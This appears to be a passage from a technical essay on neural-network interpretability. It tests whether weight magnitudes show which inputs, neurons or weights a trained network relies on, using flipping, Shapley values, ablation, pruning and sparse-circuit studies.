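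The same test works on any trained network. Each run returns all the class outputs, so testing d inputs on n cases takes n·(d + 1) runs regardless of the number of classes. Thirty yes/no inputs have over a billion patterns, so a user would have to test a random sample. If flipping an input never changes a class output in 1,000 random patterns, one can be 95% confident that flipping it changes that output in fewer than about 0.3% of all patterns. Continuous inputs need a replacement value, such as the value from another case, and the result depends on the replacements chosen.

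### Unrealistic inputs

Changing only one input often produces a combination that never occurs. Barbiero and colleagues trained on eight rows, which allow 32 single-input flips, and 12 of these produce a pattern that is not in the data. The clinic records age group as three yes/no inputs, so flipping any one of them describes a patient with either no age group or two.

These patterns can determine the result. The earlier network, which computes y as ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), is correct on all eight training rows. Flipping x3 in a training pattern never changes y if the flipped pattern is also in the training data. Over all sixteen patterns, flipping x3 changes y half the time. So y functionally depends on x3, but this may not matter to someone who will only apply the network to patterns like those in the training data. A report of the test should therefore state which patterns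 the test covered.

### Redundant inputs

Inputs can also hide each other. Suppose three yes/no inputs all record whether a patient has a fever, and the network computes

ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

A network might output 1 if at least two of three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the three inputs always agree in real patients, flipping any one of them leaves the other two in the majority and the output unchanged. Testing one input at a time on real cases therefore gives zero for every input, although the output depends entirely on these three. Flipping two of them together would reveal the dependence, but a network with 90 inputs has 4,005 pairs, and in larger groups of inputs that agree, flipping two can also leave the output unchanged.

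Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure this kind of redundancy in data. One of their quantities counts the inputs that can each provide an average piece of information about the class, and another counts the inputs on which that information critically depends. If the three inputs are all copies of the class label, the scores are 3 and 0, because any one copy is enough and none is necessary. If the class is instead the XOR of three independent coin flips, the scores are 0 and 3. Removing one input at a time therefore works well for XOR but badly for copies. The opposite is true of methods that examine each input alone.

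### Gradients and Shapley values

The derivatives of the class outputs also give a matrix of classes by inputs. They take little computation and involve only tiny changes to real cases, so they avoid most unrealistic combinations. But, like the gradient penalty, they can miss a change in output that happens entirely between input values of 0 and 1, which flipping the input detects.

Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, handle redundancy better. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that they are the only way of dividing up a total that satisfies four conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input that never contributes gets zero. If all three fever inputs are 1, and "absent" means set to 0, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3 instead of the zero that flipping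 gives.

For XOR, however, Shapley values can miss effects that flipping an input reveals. Suppose x1 and x2 are both 1. Adding x1 before x2 raises y from 0 to 1, and adding it after x2 lowers y from 1 to 0. The average is zero for x1, and likewise for x2, even though flipping either input would change y. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over several cases helps, because an input has a nonzero value when it is 1 and the other is 0. The number of possible orders also grows so fast with the number of inputs that users have to sample them. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 random orders to score 256 components of a large language model, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

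### Removing hidden neurons

Researchers can also remove a hidden neuron, usually by setting its value to zero. In the hand-built network, the absolute weights into each hidden neuron sum to 2, and so do the weights out of it. If an output of at least 0.5 counts as 1, removing the neurons one at a time causes these errors:

| Neuron removed | Sum of incoming weights | Patterns with y wrong | Patterns with z wrong |
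|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 4 of 16 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 4 of 16 | 0 |
| h3 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 16 |
| h4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing neurons with weights of the same size can therefore cause from zero to twelve errors, and in different classes. Removing h4 causes no errors because when x3 and x4 are both on, z becomes 2 instead of 1, which still counts as 1.

Dixit and colleagues tested how closely weight size and importance agree in trained networks, which a hand-built example cannot show. They used the MNIST digits and networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. For each size, they trained ten networks with an L1 penalty, ten with a penalty on squared weights (L2) and ten with no penalty. They then calculated each hidden neuron's Shapley value for accuracy, both overall and for each digit, and compared it with the mean absolute size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Each neuron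 has 784 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, so if the mean pools them, it mostly reflects the neuron's row in W1.

Without a penalty, weight size and importance were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needed, but the correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every size. Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a small unpenalised network, while in a larger one a few neurons come to dominate and acquire large weights. Rescaling may also contribute, because an L1 penalty fixes the scale of each neuron and training without a penalty does not.

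The high correlation between weight size and importance under L1 may mostly reflect the difference between neurons that the network uses and neurons that it does not. In penalised networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 160 least important did not affect accuracy, while removing the other 40 reduced it to chance. Even if weight size and importance were unrelated among those 40, the correlation across all 200 could still be 0.76. This figure assumes that the 160 have zero weight and zero importance, and that among the 40 each quantity has a standard deviation half its mean. Calculating the correlation within the 40 would show whether larger weights also mean greater importance among the neurons that matter.

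### Why this does not contradict the theory

Under L1, weight size correlates strongly with a neuron's contribution to overall accuracy, but this does not mean that W1 shows what a class depends on. If we apply the swap from the theory section and also swap the labels in the data, the neuron's contribution to overall accuracy stays the same, while its contributions to the two swapped digits are exchanged. Weight size can therefore predict overall importance perfectly and contain no information about which digit a neuron helps classify.

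Dixit and colleagues found that in networks trained with an L1 penalty, a few hub neurons contributed strongly to many digits, while the rest contributed little. A large weight from a pixel into a hub is evidence that the network uses the pixel, but the hub may pass the pixel's effect on to most of the ten digits. Without a penalty, contributions were spread more evenly, and some neurons helped with certain digits while making others worse. In networks with 50 hidden neurons, digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, relied on the most similar sets of neurons.

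### Weight norms in small layers

Gutknecht and colleagues compared several measures of importance with the damage from removing single neurons. Their MNIST networks had five hidden layers, three of which contained only five neurons each. In ten trained networks, they set each neuron in those three layers to zero and measured the fall in test accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the damage, with 50 neurons per layer:

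| Measure | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Euclidean norm of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Euclidean norm of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-based saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A neuron's vulnerability is the share of the layer's information about the digit that is lost when only that neuron's value is unknown. Gradient-based saliency is the average absolute product of the neuron's value and the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. Only vulnerability correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers. The correlation for the incoming norm, the counterpart of a row norm in W1, changed sign between layers.

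This is consistent with Dixit and colleagues' result for small unpenalised networks, since a layer of five neurons has little spare capacity. It is weaker evidence about wide layers under an L1 penalty, where they found the strongest relation. Vulnerability is not measured separately for each class here either, because it concerns information about the digit label as a whole. Replacing that label with "4 or not 4" would give a score for the digit 4 alone.

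Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a neuron, just as it can with an input. Gutknecht and colleagues trained networks while silencing one random neuron of a layer at each step. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but removing a neuron from that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average. In ordinary networks, it lowered accuracy by between 2.8% and 16.9%, depending on the layer.

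Conversely, removing a neuron can increase the loss even if the other neurons carry all its information, because the later weights stay the same and may not be set up to get it from them. Gutknecht and colleagues split this increase into a part due to lost information and a part due to the unadjusted later weights. Only the full increase measures how much the trained network depends on the neuron.

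### Removing single weights

*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. The researchers set the weights of image classifiers to zero one at a time, ranked them by the effect on accuracy, and compared this order with the order by absolute size. On CIFAR-10, only a little over 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

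Measurement noise probably explains part of the disagreement. The test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of 1/6,000. In a network with millions of weights, a great many must therefore tie in the ranking, and the order among tied weights is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removing one weight is close to noise in their larger networks, and they consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet, the smallest.

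Changing many weights together produces a clearer signal. One study divided the weights of ResNet-18, a larger classifier, into ten groups by size and added the same small amount to every weight in one group at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 45.2% for the largest weights, 14.7% for the next group and 1.3% for the smallest, compared with 6.3% for a random tenth of the weights. Multiplying the weights instead gave a loss of 74.4% for the largest group, but multiplication changes large weights by more, so addition is a fairer comparison. The paper labels these losses as percentage points, but that cannot be right for the other dataset, Mini-ImageNet, where the losses reach 72 although the accuracy scale for the same network stops at about 40%. They may be relative losses, so the ordering of the groups is more reliable than the exact values.

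Chen and colleagues also removed each group permanently and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 recovered from the removal of any group except the largest tenth, after which they stayed near chance. When the researchers divided that tenth more finely, the networks recovered almost fully from the removal of every band except a narrow one around the largest 0.1% of weights, where the damage was permanent.

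Retraining a network after removing weights shows whether the remaining weights can learn to replace them, not whether the original network depended on the removed weights.

### Pruning for one class

All these measurements of weight size concern accuracy over all classes. A pruning method can produce a separate result for each class if it measures importance on examples of that class alone. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, tried this with a method that prunes a network before training. To estimate the effect of removing a weight w, they multiply it by the derivative of the loss L and take the absolute value:

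|w · ∂L/∂w|

One pruning method keeps the weights with the highest values and trains only those. On MNIST, a network that kept 5% of its 267,000 weights had a test error of 1.6%, compared with 1.7% for the full network.

For the class-specific test, Lee and colleagues calculated these values from 100 images of a single digit and counted the surviving first-layer weights for each pixel. Displayed as an image, the counts looked like the digit. For the digit 0, the connections from the ring survived, while most from the background were pruned. They conclude that the method keeps connections from the parts of the image that best discriminate between classes.

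The formula suggests a simpler explanation. For one image, the value for a first-layer weight is

|W1(h, j) · xj · ∂L/∂u(h)|

where u(h) is the weighted sum that enters hidden neuron h. If black pixels have the value 0, a pixel that is black in all 100 images gives a value of exactly zero, whatever the network has or has not learned. Pixels that are often bright tend to give high values. The masks would therefore resemble the average image of the digit even in a network with random weights, which is what Lee and colleagues used. With a single image of an 8, the surviving connections formed that 8, and with larger mixed batches they approached the average of all the training images.

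A pixel's brightness does not determine whether it helps to distinguish between classes. The empty centre of a 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8, but this method would tend to prune the connections from those dark pixels. The masks are indexed by class through the choice of examples, but they are weak evidence about what a trained network uses for each class.

### A separate circuit for each task

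Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took a similar approach with trained networks and checked the results by intervention. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. If sparse weights alone could show what each part of a network does, they should do so most clearly in these models.

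The researchers still searched for a separate circuit for each of 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or other single channels inside the model, and the nonzero weights that connect them. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep so that the circuit was as small as possible while reaching a target loss.

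Gao and colleagues fixed each deleted node at its average value over the training data instead of setting it to zero. This matters when a node has nearly the same large value for every input. Setting such a node to zero can ruin the output even though the node carries almost no information about the input.

They tested the circuits by fixing nodes at their average values. A circuit could still do the task when every other node was fixed, but performance fell severely when only the circuit's own nodes were fixed. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data.

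The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records its type, and an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) carries the type to the end of the string. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the rest of the model and these two neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

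They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and components they left out of their description add another 1,217. Even in a model with so few nonzero weights, one would need examples of the task to find which connections it uses.

Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the counting circuit to predict new errors. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so extra brackets in a comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should make it treat a nested list as flat. Both changes caused the predicted errors in the full sparse model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a match on the original examples, because the new inputs were not used to find the circuit. Gao and colleagues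 caution that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that some nodes serve several tasks.

### When a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a weight instead of a task. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have another language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, the rule might be that the current word is "import" or "from".

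Restoring the removed weight only where a rule applies should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply should undo at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered all of it would pass both tests trivially.

In a repeat of the test on ten new samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. These are low estimates, because the rules could describe only nearby words and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

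One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The procedure gave these weights different rules, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Adding their absolute values would combine these roles into a single number. Even a correct rule describes only when a weight matters, and the same weight can take part in many circuits.

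### Connections that depend on context

Some connections have no fixed meaning that anyone could read from the weights. *Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), examines this problem in language models whose internal layers have been approximated by transcoders. A transcoder replaces a layer with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one is a product:

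activation of the earlier feature × connection strength

The weights set the strength of the connection between two features, but their activations depend on the text. Even a very strong connection has no effect if the earlier feature is inactive, and attention between words can also change the effect.

Their method, WeightLens, therefore uses the weights only to propose an explanation. It looks for unusually strong connections to a feature from words or from earlier features it has already described. It then runs the candidate words through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. Someone reading W1 could likewise treat large weights as suggestions and flip the inputs to check them.

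WeightLens found a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, the middle layers had the fewest confirmed descriptions. One test was whether a description led to new examples that activated the feature. On this test, WeightLens descriptions matched or beat those based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. They did worse when the test was whether the feature stayed inactive on other texts, probably because many features also respond to context. Where WeightLens found no confirmed description, descriptions based on activating texts were usually poor as well, so the remaining features are hard to describe with either method.
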